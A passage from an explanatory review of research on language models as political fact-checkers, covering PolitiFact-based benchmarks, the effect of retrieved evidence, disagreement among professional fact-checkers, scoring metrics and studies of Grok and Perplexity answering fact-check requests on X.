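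The second score is based on who shares a site and doesn't directly measure the accuracy or slant of its articles. If Democrats shared outlets with high reliability ratings more than Republicans did, any model that preferred those outlets would score left of centre. DeVerna and colleagues mention this possibility but leave the cause open. The data also don't show whether the cited sources changed any verdicts. Testing that would require comparing the models' errors on claims by Republicans and by Democrats, with and without search.

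The mix of sources also depends on the question and the system. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) audited six chatbots on questions about BBC news stories and found that they cited English Wikipedia more than any other source overall, even though five of the six BBC services in the test publish in other languages.

### With PolitiFact's summaries

For the last condition, GPT-3.5 summarised each PolitiFact article in one paragraph. The researchers added the rating to the end of each summary, so the one for Platner's claim would end with "(PolitiFact verdict: Mostly True)". For each test claim, a program searched a database of these summaries for the ones most similar to the claim and its speaker, and gave the model the top three, six or nine.

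The summary of the article on the claim itself ranked first for at least half of the claims, in the top three for 96% and in the top six for 98%. When the prompt included six summaries, it therefore contained the correct answer, labelled as the verdict, for 98% of the claims.

The score of 0.90 is a poor measure of how well models judge claims, because the summaries they were given end with the ruling. A program that found the right summary and copied its last few words would have done better than any of the models. With six summaries, DeepSeek-V3 matched 85% of the verdicts. When it gave a rating, it was right about 97% of the time, so it probably lost most of its points by answering "Not enough information" even though the summaries contained the ruling. The paper's 233% relative improvement, averaged across all models and settings, is so large mainly because the scores from memory are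 so low.

Most of the remaining errors were on Pants on Fire claims. With both search and summaries, GPT-4o recognised at least 93% of the claims with each other rating but only 64% of those rated Pants on Fire. It gave too many "False" answers, which suggests that it used that label instead. The program that retrieved the summaries did worse on Pants on Fire claims, but it missed the right summary for only about 2% of all claims, or some 120, which could explain at most half of the roughly 300 Pants on Fire errors. In the other cases GPT-4o apparently had the ruling, or a page containing it, in its input and still chose the milder label. It may have applied its own standard for what counts as ridiculous.

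DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models reason well enough about evidence and mainly lack access to the right information. Their experiment doesn't support the first claim, because the evidence they supplied included the conclusion. Shukla and colleagues ran a more informative test by removing the verdict and commentary from PolitiFact's articles. Their system did better with the stripped articles than from memory, but its score of 0.38 was still far below 0.90, even though a human reporter had already found the evidence.

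There is still a good practical argument for the design. Politicians repeat themselves and each other, and PolitiFact had checked similar claims about other senators before it checked Platner's claim about Collins. A chatbot that matched a claim to an existing fact-check and gave the ruling with a link would be useful to most people who ask about it. Keeping the whole archive in the database made the matching more realistic, although the researchers tested only a quarter of it. But the search was easier than it would be in practice, because the program used PolitiFact's wording of the claim and the speaker's name. Someone who half remembers a video would type something vaguer.

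Fact-checks of similar claims could mislead a model. If someone had asked about Collins on 9 June, the night of Platner's speech and the day before PolitiFact's article appeared, the program would probably have returned the older checks of other senators, each ending with a verdict. A model that copied one of these verdicts would be judging Collins by another senator's voting record. The researchers could have tested whether models avoid this mistake by removing each claim's own summary from the database and leaving all the others in, but none of their conditions did so.

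The matching summary was missing for about 3% of the claims, and the experiment measured whether models declined to answer in those cases. The models did poorly, often giving a rating when the summary was missing and often declining when it was supplied. The criterion is somewhat unfair, since a model might know the facts or find them in a related summary, but this is the only part of the experiment that resembles checking a new claim.

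### When the retrieved text is wrong or out of date

PolitiFact's summaries are about the best text a model could receive. In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave models much less reliable text, taken from Reddit posts. Their benchmark, RAGuard, has 2,648 PolitiFact claims by US presidential candidates, about half true and half false after they dropped the intermediate ratings. They used Google to collect up to ten Reddit posts per claim, 16,331 in all. GPT-4 then judged each claim using one post at a time. The researchers labelled a post supporting if GPT-4's verdict was right and misleading if it was wrong. Nearly three-quarters of the posts were unrelated to the verdict.

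They tested eight models. The table gives the accuracy of five of them.

| Model | No posts | Most similar post | Five most similar posts | Only misleading posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 70.1% | 68.6% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0% | 66.9% | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 64.8% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
| o4-mini | 63.7% | 62.8% | 63.1% | 33.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5% | 59.4% | 61.4% | 36.8% |

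With only two labels and no half-truths, GPT-4o is right on 67% of these claims from memory, against 27% on the six-step scale.

All eight models did worse with retrieved posts than without them, though o4-mini's drop was small enough to be noise. The prompts warned that the posts might be irrelevant or wrong. In one example, a model rejected a true claim about 2010 because a post gave a different figure for the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

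The way the researchers chose the posts explains part of the drop in the last column. They counted a post as misleading if GPT-4 got the claim wrong after reading it, and some of those claims may be ones that models get wrong anyway. Only 788 of the claims have any misleading post. The fair comparison would be each model's accuracy from memory on those same claims, which is probably lower than the figure in the first column. Other models agreed fairly well with GPT-4 on whether a post was supporting or misleading, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.65 for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

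Zeng and colleagues also gave 64 claims to four people. The two with little knowledge of politics became more accurate when they read the posts, while the two with doctoral-level training in neighbouring fields stayed about as accurate. Models became less accurate on the same claims. Four people are too few to establish a difference between humans and machines, but the comparison suggests that the posts contain useful information for a reader who can weigh them.

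A corpus made up entirely of Reddit posts is a harder setting than the open web, where a search would also return official statistics and news reports. News articles can also make models do worse if they come from the wrong period. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 1,165 PolitiFact claims from January 2021 to October 2024, with and without ten articles from a news database. The database went back only to January 2024, so for the 76% of claims that were older, the models received recent articles that resembled the claim. Overall, GPT-4o did worse with the articles than from memory. On the claims from 2024, it did clearly better with articles, and GPT-4o mini with articles matched GPT-4o without them.

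The researchers attribute the reversal to the availability of news from the time of the claim. Another possible reason is that GPT-4o mini's training data ends in October 2023, so the model has the least information about the 2024 claims and any evidence could help it most there. Both explanations support giving a model dated articles from around the time of the claim, and no articles if none from that time are available.

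### True claims are harder to recognise than false ones

Models often identify false statements more accurately than others, but scores averaged over all claims hide this difference. In *Fact-checking with Generative AI*, Kuznetsova, Vitulano and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including ChatGPT 4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, on 16,513 statements that journalists had rated true, false or mixed. ChatGPT 4 and Gemini were the most accurate, but overall performance was modest. The models were better at identifying false statements, especially about Covid-19, American political controversies and social issues. The researchers suggest that the models' developers may have added extra safeguards for these subjects.

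A general tendency to answer "false" would also produce this result, and there are signs of one in models from 2026. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to score how misleading 2,159 PolitiFact claims were. Its macro-F1 was 0.725, and it caught 91% of the claims rated False or Mostly False but recognised only 66% of those rated True or Mostly True. Because true claims made up just 9% of the set, most of the claims GPT-5.4 passed as true were ones fact-checkers had rated False or Mostly False (about 180 of 312, going by the published rates).

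AlDahoul and Zaki found a similar imbalance in October 2026. They tested seven commercial models on redacted PolitiFact claims, without search and with reasoning switched off or set low where a model had that setting. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on true claims and accuracy on false ones, on which guessing scores 0.50. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, at 0.79. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.62 and 0.63 because they called 68–70% of the true claims false. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 scored in between, so newer models still get many verdicts wrong when they answer quickly from memory.

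### Whether the order holds for newer models

The models in DeVerna and colleagues' study date from 2024 and early 2025. *CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the study with newer models. Its claims come from X, where volunteers attach corrections called Community Notes to misleading posts, and a note appears only after people with differing views have rated it helpful. GPT-5.5 turned posts and their notes from 2025 into 15,992 short claims, labelled false if the note refuted them and true if the note supported them. The table gives macro-F1 on the 501 English test claims about politics. Always answering "true" would score 0.39 on these claims.

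| Model | Direct answer | With reasoning | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.81 |

Models still score much higher with search than from memory, and this now holds for Google's model too. The effect of reasoning is now less clear. It added 13 points for Grok and 16 for GPT-5 nano, far more than in the older study, but Gemini hardly changed, and two open Qwen models lost five and six points. Reasoning may help models that otherwise answer too quickly. Capability alone can't explain the results, because Aya Expanse 32B, an open model from 2024, scored 0.72 without reasoning, higher than Grok scored with it.

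In a fourth condition, Singh and colleagues supplied the links that the note's author had cited. This raised macro-F1 over all languages and topics by 2.0 points for Grok and 1.5 for GPT-5 nano. Gemini's score fell by 0.7 points, which could be chance. The gains are much smaller than those from PolitiFact's summaries because the models could already search, and because the summaries ended with the answer, whereas the links lead to evidence. With the links, Grok also cited fewer pages per claim, 13.9 instead of 21.9, and drew more of them from sites the volunteers had used.

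The search scores probably overstate the models' ability. The notes were already public when the models searched for evidence, and X was among the sites they cited. The researchers remark that most of the checking is done once a helpful note exists. Many of the true claims also restate a correction, so they may be easy to confirm from the sources it cites. However, even a perfect checker would have lost about a tenth of the points, because in an audit the labels agreed with an independent judgement of the facts for 90.3% of the claims. On the 154 new claims that passed He and colleagues' contamination check, the best macro-F1 with search was 0.56, though that test had more labels to choose from.

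Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has come closest to measuring how a published fact-check affects current systems. From February 2026, its reporters asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about each claim they were checking, just before publishing and again afterwards. Full Fact (2026) counted 39 major errors in five months. After publication, Grok corrected its answer about a fake picture of burning ambulances and one Gemini model corrected its answer about an invented confrontation in the House of Commons, both citing the charity's articles. Every model that had treated a fake photograph from a Ryanair flight as real also changed its answer. However, two Gemini models still described an AI-generated image of Earth as real, and Grok corrected one statement about New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but added that he was not the mayor.

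Models therefore answer less reliably when a ruling is on the web than when it is in the prompt, where DeVerna and colleagues put it. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so its count of errors can't be turned into an error rate, and most of the errors concern pictures and videos. It used the companies' developer interfaces. OpenAI objected that this is not the usual ChatGPT experience, and Google that the Gemini models were out of date. Google added that its consumer website debunked all the claims when it retested them. But by then Full Fact's articles about the claims were online, so the retest can't show what Gemini would have answered on the day a claim appeared.

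Performance also varies among products built on web search. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports on a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories, while the AI summaries shown above search results did worse.

Agreement between chatbots that search the web is weak evidence that they are right, because they can easily find the same misleading page. *Fact-check?* (2026) compared the verdicts that Grok gives users on X with those of Perplexity, a search chatbot. Among the claims that Perplexity could settle, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. In an earlier study by Renault and colleagues, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts, and Grok's verdicts agreed with theirs 57.9% of the time. The two studies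 used different posts, and the earlier one included "uncertain" as a third category, which makes agreement harder.

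## Published verdicts as the answer key

A model can get every fact about Susan Collins's voting record right and still be marked wrong for rating Graham Platner's claim Half True when PolitiFact rated it Mostly True. The rate at which professional fact-checkers disagree on the same claims gives a rough estimate of how much of a model's error could be a difference of judgement.

### Two organisations, one claim

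*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker, a column that awards up to four Pinocchios. PolitiFact had published 1,178 checks of the 2016 presidential candidates and the *Post* 325, but only 77 statements appeared in both sets. According to the overview article *Fact checking*, the two outlets gave the same rating to 49 of the 77 (64%) and close ratings to another 22, for a total of 92%. The outlets agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods but much less on claims around Half True and Mostly False. The study of Grok and Perplexity gives a similar rate of agreement between fact-checkers, 64.0%.

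The abstract of an earlier version of Lim's paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. That version also reported that a fifth of the statements both outlets had rated received completely opposite ratings. Poynter (2017), which now owns PolitiFact, went through the tables and found no such pair. Lim had split both scales in the middle, with Half True and Two Pinocchios on the "true" side, so a claim that PolitiFact rated Mostly False and the *Post* gave Two Pinocchios counted as a contradiction. Poynter counted 15 disagreements of this type among 71 statements, so the outlets agreed on 79%.

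Merging the scale into two halves removes far less of the disagreement than accepting any rating within a step or so, because the cut runs through the part of the scale where fact-checkers differ most. PolitiFact's editor at the time, Angie Holan, told Poynter that the scales don't line up one to one, and that One Pinocchio could mean either Mostly True or Half True. FACT5, the benchmark of 150 hard statements, uses the kind of fixed conversion she objected to.

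*"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) is a larger comparison of PolitiFact and Snopes, a site known for debunking internet rumours. Of 11,639 Snopes articles published between January 2016 and August 2022, 749 matched a PolitiFact check. Counting Pants on Fire as False, the ratings were identical for 521 of these (69.6%). Merging False with Mostly False and True with Mostly True raised agreement only to 74.2%. The researchers then read the 228 cases in which the original ratings differed.

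| Why the ratings differed | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Snopes used a label that PolitiFact lacks | 98 | Miscaptioned, Scam, Satire |
| The outlets focused on different things | 59 | Congress gave itself a 21% pay rise. Snopes: False, since salaries had not changed since 2009. PolitiFact: Mostly False, since office budgets had grown |
| The claims were not quite the same | 57 | Five people died in the Capitol riot (True). Only one person died that day (False) |
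| The outlets published at different times | 13 | The rapper DMX had a Covid-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Snopes: Unproven. PolitiFact, three days later: False |
| Direct contradiction | 1 | Ben Carson said illegal immigrants caught voting should lose their citizenship. Snopes: Mostly True. PolitiFact: Mostly False |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the outlets agree almost perfectly, with one contradiction in 749 claims. That fairly answers whether readers get conflicting information, but a benchmark that used one outlet's ratings as its answer key would count the other's as wrong in all 59 cases where they differed only in focus. The ratings were identical in 521 of 594 pairs, or 88%, after excluding pairs that were not the same claim and those where Snopes used a label of its own.

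Even 88% may be too high. A program matched the claims by comparing their words, giving rare words more weight. *Matching claims appendix* (2023) reports that a quarter of the program's matches were wrong when it was tested on Lim's hand-labelled data. The researchers read only the disagreements by hand, so they could have counted wrongly matched claims as agreements. This could easily happen because both outlets rate most claims false.

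Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, looked at Donald Trump's first term, when the *Washington Post* tried to log every false or misleading thing he said. Its database of 30,573 entries included 77.4% of the 513 statements that PolitiFact had rated Half True or lower. Across the 109 statements that both outlets rated, the correlation between their ratings was 0.45. They agreed almost completely on claims PolitiFact rated Pants on Fire, but claims it rated Half True received two, three or four Pinocchios from the *Post* in no clear pattern. Trump's statement that he had won awards for environmental protection got four Pinocchios, while PolitiFact rated it Half True because he had once received an award for donating land in New York State.

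The researchers found almost no disagreement about whether a statement was true or false. But the *Post*'s database contains no statements that the newspaper judged true, so an outright conflict could appear only where PolitiFact had rated a statement True or Mostly True. PolitiFact gave those ratings to 64 statements, one of which was in the database.

### What one step costs

Accuracy penalizes a wrong label equally whether it is close to the correct one or far from it. Macro-F1 has the same weakness, because a wrong answer lowers recall for one label and precision for another, however far apart the two labels are.

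Here are two invented models, each tested on six claims.

| Answer key | Model A | Steps off | Model B | Steps off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Mostly True | 1 | False | 4 |
| Mostly True | Mostly True | 0 | Mostly True | 0 |
| Half True | Mostly False | 1 | Mostly False | 1 |
| Mostly False | Mostly False | 0 | Mostly False | 0 |
| False | False | 0 | False | 0 |
| Pants on Fire | False | 1 | Mostly True | 4 |

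Both models have an accuracy of 50% and a macro-F1 of 0.33, although model B rates a ridiculous falsehood as mostly true. Their average distances from the answer key differ, at 0.5 steps for model A and 1.5 for model B.

Distance has a weakness of its own, which is that it rewards hedging. A program that answered "Half True" to all six claims would also be 1.5 steps off on average, no worse than model B. On the 6,637 ratings in PolitiFact's July 2026 listing, always answering "Mostly False" would put a program 1.33 steps from the key, closer than always answering "False" (1.58), which is the best blind guess for accuracy. Weighted kappa corrects for this:

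κ = 1 − D / E

D is the average distance between the model's answers and the key. E is the average distance expected if the same answers were assigned to the claims at random. Models A and B give the same six answers in a different order, so E is 1.72 for both. Model A scores 1 − 0.5/1.72 = 0.71 and model B scores 0.13. The program that always answers "Half True" scores zero because shuffling identical answers changes nothing, so D equals E.

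Scoring a model by how many steps its rating is from the published verdict assumes that the steps are equally large, but on PolitiFact's scale, Pants on Fire differs from False only in that the claim is also ridiculous. Testers can set the distances themselves, for example by counting False and Pants on Fire as the same rating, as long as they do so before they see any scores.

### Which statements get checked

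PolitiFact favours significant and doubtful statements when choosing what to check, so its archive is not a representative sample of what politicians say. Outlets also choose claims differently. Lee and colleagues found that 28.65% of Snopes's checks ended in True or Mostly True, compared with 10.95% of PolitiFact's, so the share of true claims in an archive depends heavily on editors' choices.

The choice of speakers is just as uneven. *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans* (Greene, Pisharody and colleagues, 2024) counted PolitiFact's checks of every member of Congress from 2018 to 2021. Most members had none, and 20% of members accounted for 90% of the checks. Bernie Sanders had more than all the members from 22 states combined. Fact-checkers rarely check state and local politicians. Duke Reporters' Lab's *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to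 elude scrutiny* found checks of 47 state legislators, out of 7,386 seats, and of seven mayors in more than 1,400 cities. Trump alone had 1,300 PolitiFact checks by 2026, PolitiFact reporter Louis Jacobson told iMEdD Lab, a Greek journalism outlet. Greene and colleagues warn that a tool built on PolitiFact's data may not work on claims by less prominent politicians if those politicians make different kinds of claims.

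Economists have tried to work out fact-checkers' motives from what they publish. In *Why Us and not Them?*, Andreottola and Louis-Sidois (2025) counted about 2,200 PolitiFact checks of Republicans and 1,200 of Democrats between January 2009 and January 2013. PolitiFact rated 69% of the Republicans' statements Half True or lower, and 56% of the Democrats'. To see what could produce both gaps, they built a model in which two politicians compete for votes, either may invent a fact when she lacks a true one, and a fact-checker can check only one politician.

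A checker who wants to catch falsehoods, no matter whose they are, would concentrate on a politician who invented facts more often. She would expect this and become more careful, until a check of either politician was equally likely to turn up a falsehood. A neutral checker should therefore find the same share of falsehoods on both sides, even if one side more often lacks true facts. PolitiFact's numbers don't fit that prediction. They fit a checker who strongly favours Democrats and likes to confirm their true claims as well as expose Republicans' false ones. Under other conditions they also fit a mild bias against Democrats, because a checker slightly keener to catch Democrats would make them more careful and then find fewer falsehoods among them.

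The model assumes that politicians adjust to the risk of being checked and that the checker cares only about truth and party. PolitiFact also considers what is in the news. In 2011 and 2012, the Republicans had a crowded presidential primary, while Barack Obama was almost unopposed for his party's nomination. This could explain part of the difference in numbers without any bias, but it doesn't obviously explain the difference in ratings.

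Politicians react to being checked. In *Fact-Checking Politicians*, Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026) ran an experiment with Pagella Politica, the Italian outlet whose archive supplies VeryfIT. Each week for ten weeks in 2021, they randomly chose one politician from those in a group of 55 mid-ranking members of parliament who had said something incorrect the week before. Pagella Politica checked one of that politician's incorrect statements, also chosen at random. The checked politicians then made fewer incorrect statements, by more than a quarter of a standard deviation, and the effect lasted up to eight weeks. They didn't make more correct statements, but instead said less or said things that nobody could verify.

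An archive therefore lacks the claims nobody chose to check and those that politicians made too vague to check. The experiment suggests a way to fill the first gap. The researchers collected all the statements by these politicians that the main Italian news agencies carried, then used a trained classifier to pick out the checkable ones. A benchmark maker could draw claims at random from such a pool and pay fact-checkers to rate them. Many of the claims would be dull, but the score would measure performance on political speech rather than on the claims editors found interesting.

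### The dispute over bias

Critics say that fact-checkers read some speakers literally and others charitably. In *Checking the Fact Checkers*, Friedman gives an example from PunditFact, PolitiFact's project on media commentators. PunditFact gave a Mostly True rating to the statement that the people who wanted Obama impeached were all white, all older and on the far right of the Republican Party. Friedman objects that it tested a much weaker claim, that such people were more likely than others to want impeachment. He argues that a remark by the conservative host Lou Dobbs got the opposite treatment.

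Others object to rating opinions at all. AEI, a conservative think tank, objects to PolitiFact's Mostly False rating of Trump's claim that he had stopped six wars. Nobody can observe what would have happened without him, so AEI sees only a difference of opinion about the evidence. AllSides' *6 Ways Fact Checkers are Biased* cites PolitiFact's rejection of the claim that Kyle Rittenhouse, who shot three men during unrest in 2020, had possessed his rifle legally. A judge later threw out the weapons charge, reportedly because the law was unclear, and PolitiFact published a long defence of its conclusion. A model with access to the judge's decision could reasonably give a different verdict from the answer key.

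Examples picked by critics can't show how common problems with published verdicts are. Nieminen and Sankari (2021), in *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks*, drew a random sample of 858 checks from 2007 to 2019 and judged them against 24 criteria. They found that PolitiFact based its checks on evidence, published its sources, took the immediate context into account and didn't accuse speakers of lying. But in 279 cases (33%) it gave one rating to a statement containing several claims, and in 92 (11%) it rated something they considered uncheckable, such as a prediction or a vague remark. The two coders often disagreed about why a claim was uncheckable, so the 11% figure is less reliable than the 33%.

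Statements that bundle several claims cause particular trouble for a benchmark. If a politician says that her opponent is an ex-convict and an immigrant, and only one of these is true, the fact-checker has to combine them into a single rating. A model that judged each part correctly could still choose a different rating, because the rating definitions include no rule for combining the parts.

Fact-checkers reply that critics expect the ratings to do something they were never meant to do. According to Greene and colleagues, PolitiFact's founder, Bill Adair, says it chooses statements by news judgement and tries to balance the parties. Michelle Amazeen, a communication scholar, answers the complaint about selection by saying that fact-checking is meant to inform people about particular claims, not to establish who lies most. Holan compared the ratings to a reviewer's stars, which lead readers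 to the longer review. Graves (2017) observed fact-checkers at work and, in *Anatomy of a Fact Check*, defends their methods against the charge that politics is too value-laden for objective checking.

That defence is reasonable for journalism but not for benchmarks. A test that keeps only the rating omits the review, and a test-maker who reports one accuracy figure for the archive is treating the ratings as measurements.

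The evidence on bias is mixed and concerns the selection of statements more than their ratings. Greene and colleagues found no sign that PolitiFact checked Republicans in Congress more often than Democrats after accounting for prominence, leadership posts and similar factors. The estimated difference was 0.03 checks per member per year, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.16. Since the average member received only 0.38, a moderate difference is still possible. This result doesn't contradict the imbalance that Andreottola and Louis-Sidois counted, because their count comes from an earlier decade and includes presidents, candidates and governors.

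Louis-Sidois (2025), in *Both Judge and Party?*, found that six French fact-checkers, all attached to media outlets, were less likely to check figures who shared their outlet's political leaning. When they did check these figures, they more often picked statements that turned out to be correct. These differences grew before elections, and he reports similar results for US fact-checkers.

Bias in the ratings themselves is harder to test. PolitiFact broadly agrees with Snopes and the *Post*, so it probably isn't applying a standard of its own, but all three could share a political leaning. A better test would have editors rate pairs of claims, one from each party, with equally strong evidence and the speakers' names removed. Until someone runs this test, a model's more frequent disagreement with the published verdicts on one party's claims isn't enough to show that the model is biased, because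 the verdicts may be biased.

### How high a meaningful score can go

Agreement between fact-checkers gives a rough idea of the best score an honest checker could get. Suppose every claim has one rating that careful editors would eventually settle on. Each outlet publishes that rating with probability p. Otherwise it misses by one step, in either direction equally often and independently of the other outlet. The two agree when both are right or both miss the same way:

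agreement = p² + (1 − p)² / 2

Lim's 64% gives p = 0.78, and the 88% calculated from the Snopes comparison gives p = 0.94. A perfect checker would then match PolitiFact's rating on between 78% and 94% of claims. The remaining claims would be scored as the checker's errors, although the mistakes would be PolitiFact's.

These limits are approximate. With 77 statements, Lim's percentage could easily be ten points off in either direction. Part of the disagreement comes from converting Pinocchios to the Truth-O-Meter, which would make 78% too low. But fact-checkers read each other (PolitiFact cited Snopes's article on DMX), so they may share mistakes, which would make both look more reliable than they are. The limit must also be lower for Half True and Mostly False claims than for outright falsehoods, so a benchmark with many half-truths has a lower limit overall.

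Disagreement among fact-checkers can't account for a score as low as the 42% that the best model in DeVerna and colleagues' study reached from memory. GPT-4o's 77% with web search is close to the lower estimate of what a perfect checker working independently would score. DeepSeek-V3 scored 97% on the claims it rated after reading PolitiFact's summaries, which is higher than such a checker would score under either estimate.

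With verdicts reduced to two labels and Half True counted as true, the best Llama model that Sahitaj and colleagues tested scored 73.4% with search results. With ratings divided the same way, the *Post* and PolitiFact agreed on 79% of the candidates' statements. The comparison is loose because the claims are different, but a score in the seventies on such a test shouldn't be read as a failure on a quarter of the claims.

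A benchmark can lower the limit further by leaving out evidence the editors had. Singh and colleagues, in their paper on claim difficulty, searched Bing for claims PolitiFact had checked and found that, on average, fewer than 10% of the websites PolitiFact had cited appeared in the top 50 results. About 40% of a sample of PolitiFact's sources were hard for software to read because of obstacles such as paywalls, tables and videos. A model may therefore reasonably reach a different verdict because it read different evidence.

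Comparing outlets may become harder as fact-checking projects close. Ryan (2026), writing for Duke Reporters' Lab, counted 10 new projects in 2025 and more than 30 that stopped posting. Glenn Kessler, the *Washington Post*'s longtime fact-checker, took a buyout that July. PolitiFact could measure the limit for its own ratings directly by giving a fresh panel of three editors a few hundred old claims, with the reporters' evidence but without the verdicts.

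## From a benchmark score to reliability on public claims

Even a benchmark with a flawless answer key and no leaks would measure a model only on the claims it contains. People ask chatbots about claims that no editor selected, and they often get details wrong in their questions. The product they use may also differ from the model that researchers tested.

### The same errors on a different mix of claims

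*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* also tested the smaller GPT-5.4 mini on the 2,159 PolitiFact claims it used to test GPT-5.4. PolitiFact had rated 1,958 of the claims False or Mostly False and 201 True or Mostly True. Without web search, GPT-5.4 mini identified 92.3% of the false group as false but only 52.2% of the true group as true. Those rates give the following counts.

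| | Model answers "false" | Model answers "true" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact: False or Mostly False | 1,807 | 151 | 1,958 |
| PolitiFact: True or Mostly True | 96 | 105 | 201 |

The model was right on 1,912 claims, or 88.6%, which is less than the 90.7% that a program would get by always answering "false".

These figures depend on a threshold. GPT-5.4 mini rated how misleading each claim was from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.86 or more as "false". They chose that value after seeing the scores for the same 2,159 claims, which tends to inflate the result. The threshold is also lenient toward true claims. Claims with a published verdict of True averaged 0.66 and those with Mostly True averaged 0.76, so a threshold of 0.5 would probably have counted most of them as false.

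The prompt may explain some of the rejections. It listed missing context among the signs of a misleading post, and two-thirds of the "true" claims were rated only Mostly True, so PolitiFact had found some context missing too. Under that instruction, the model could give Platner's claim about Collins a high score without getting any fact wrong.

What a "false" verdict from this model is worth depends on how many of the claims it receives are false:

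share of "false" verdicts that are right = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

Here p is the share of claims that are false, R is the share of false claims the model catches (0.923), and F is the share of true claims it wrongly rejects (0.478). Only p varies in the table.

| Share of claims that are false | Accuracy | Always giving the more common answer | "False" verdicts that are right | "True" verdicts that are right |
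|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90.7% (the PolitiFact set) | 89% | 91% | 95% | 41% |
| 50% | 72% | 50% | 66% | 87% |
| 10% | 56% | 90% | 18% | 98% |

In the last row, 100 of every 1,000 claims are false. The model catches 92 of them but also rejects 430 of the 900 true ones, so only 92 of its 522 "false" verdicts are right. Someone who had seen the PolitiFact results would have expected 95% to be right. With this mix of claims, the model could reject no more than about 10% of true claims if half of its "false" verdicts were to be right, and no more than about 1% if nine in ten were.

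The calculation assumes that the error rates stay the same when the claims change. They may well be lower for everyday claims, because the true claims in PolitiFact's archive are mostly ones somebody had reason to doubt. The researchers ran GPT-5.4 mini with the same threshold on 200 social media posts, of which student assistants had labelled 109 false and 91 true. The PolitiFact error rates predict a macro-F1 of 0.72 on that mix, and the model scored 0.728. This is some evidence that the rates carry over to social media, though other combinations of errors could produce the same score.

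### How many doubted claims are true

For a chatbot, p should be the share of false claims among those its users ask about. Wack and Warren, in *Fact-check?*, estimated it from public questions to Grok on X. They took a 10% sample of the replies in January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and contained a phrase such as "is this true", 47,899 in all. After they dropped deleted posts and replies, Grok had given a true or false verdict on 19,042 posts and called 51.4% of them true.

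Fact-checkers publish a very different mix of verdicts. Wack and Warren calculate that 8% of the verdicts from 39 English-language organisations were "true". Among the 26 that had published at least 500 checks, the median share was 1.1%. The exception is Wisconsin Watch, a news outlet that answers readers' questions with a yes or a no, where the share was 74%. This suggests that the low share elsewhere comes largely from which claims organisations choose to check, and a model tuned to their archives would be tuned to the wrong mix for answering the public's questions.

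Grok rated 51.4% of the posts true, but the share that were actually accurate may differ. If Grok made errors at GPT-5.4 mini's rates, it would call only 52.2% of the posts true even if all of them were accurate, so a result of 51.4% would mean that almost all the posts people doubted were accurate. Grok's errors are probably more balanced than that. When the researchers had Perplexity judge a sample of the same posts, it agreed with Grok's "true" and "false" verdicts at similar rates. Using Perplexity's answers as the reference, the share of true posts was 50.2%. About half is the best available estimate, but it relies on two chatbots that could make the same mistakes.

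A true-or-false test also leaves out some of the claims people ask about. Grok gave a mixed verdict on a further 20% of the posts it answered.

### Fact-check requests on X

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied how accurate such answers are. They collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that X users sent to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. According to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X asked whether a post was true.

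The researchers compared the bots' ratings of a sample of 100 posts with those of professional fact-checkers. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. A revision from September 2026, which *Fact-check?* cites, used 188 posts and found a much smaller gap. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, nearly as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%).

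A bot can match the rate at which professional fact-checkers agree with each other and still be wrong often, because professionals working separately disagree on four posts in ten. Grok and Perplexity agreed on only 52.6% of the posts that both rated. On 13.6%, or roughly one in seven, one rated the post true and the other rated it false, so the verdict depended on which bot the user asked. Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok, and much less likely to ask Perplexity.

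Renault and colleagues also queried Grok through its developer interface, which benchmarks normally use. The versions they reached this way agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, and about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. A model's benchmark score may therefore overstate the reliability of the answers users get from a product with the same name.

Grok's answers are also hard for users to check. Wack and Warren found that 30% of the replies named a source or gave a link, while 60% referred only to unnamed reports or searches. Grok's big advantage is speed. Half of its replies came within 59 seconds. X displayed a Community Note on only 3.3% of the posts, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

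Quality also varies from post to post. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that during that year's Middle East conflict, Grok sometimes missed manipulated material and at other times answered correctly and cited fact-checkers, including Factnameh, which ASL19 publishes.

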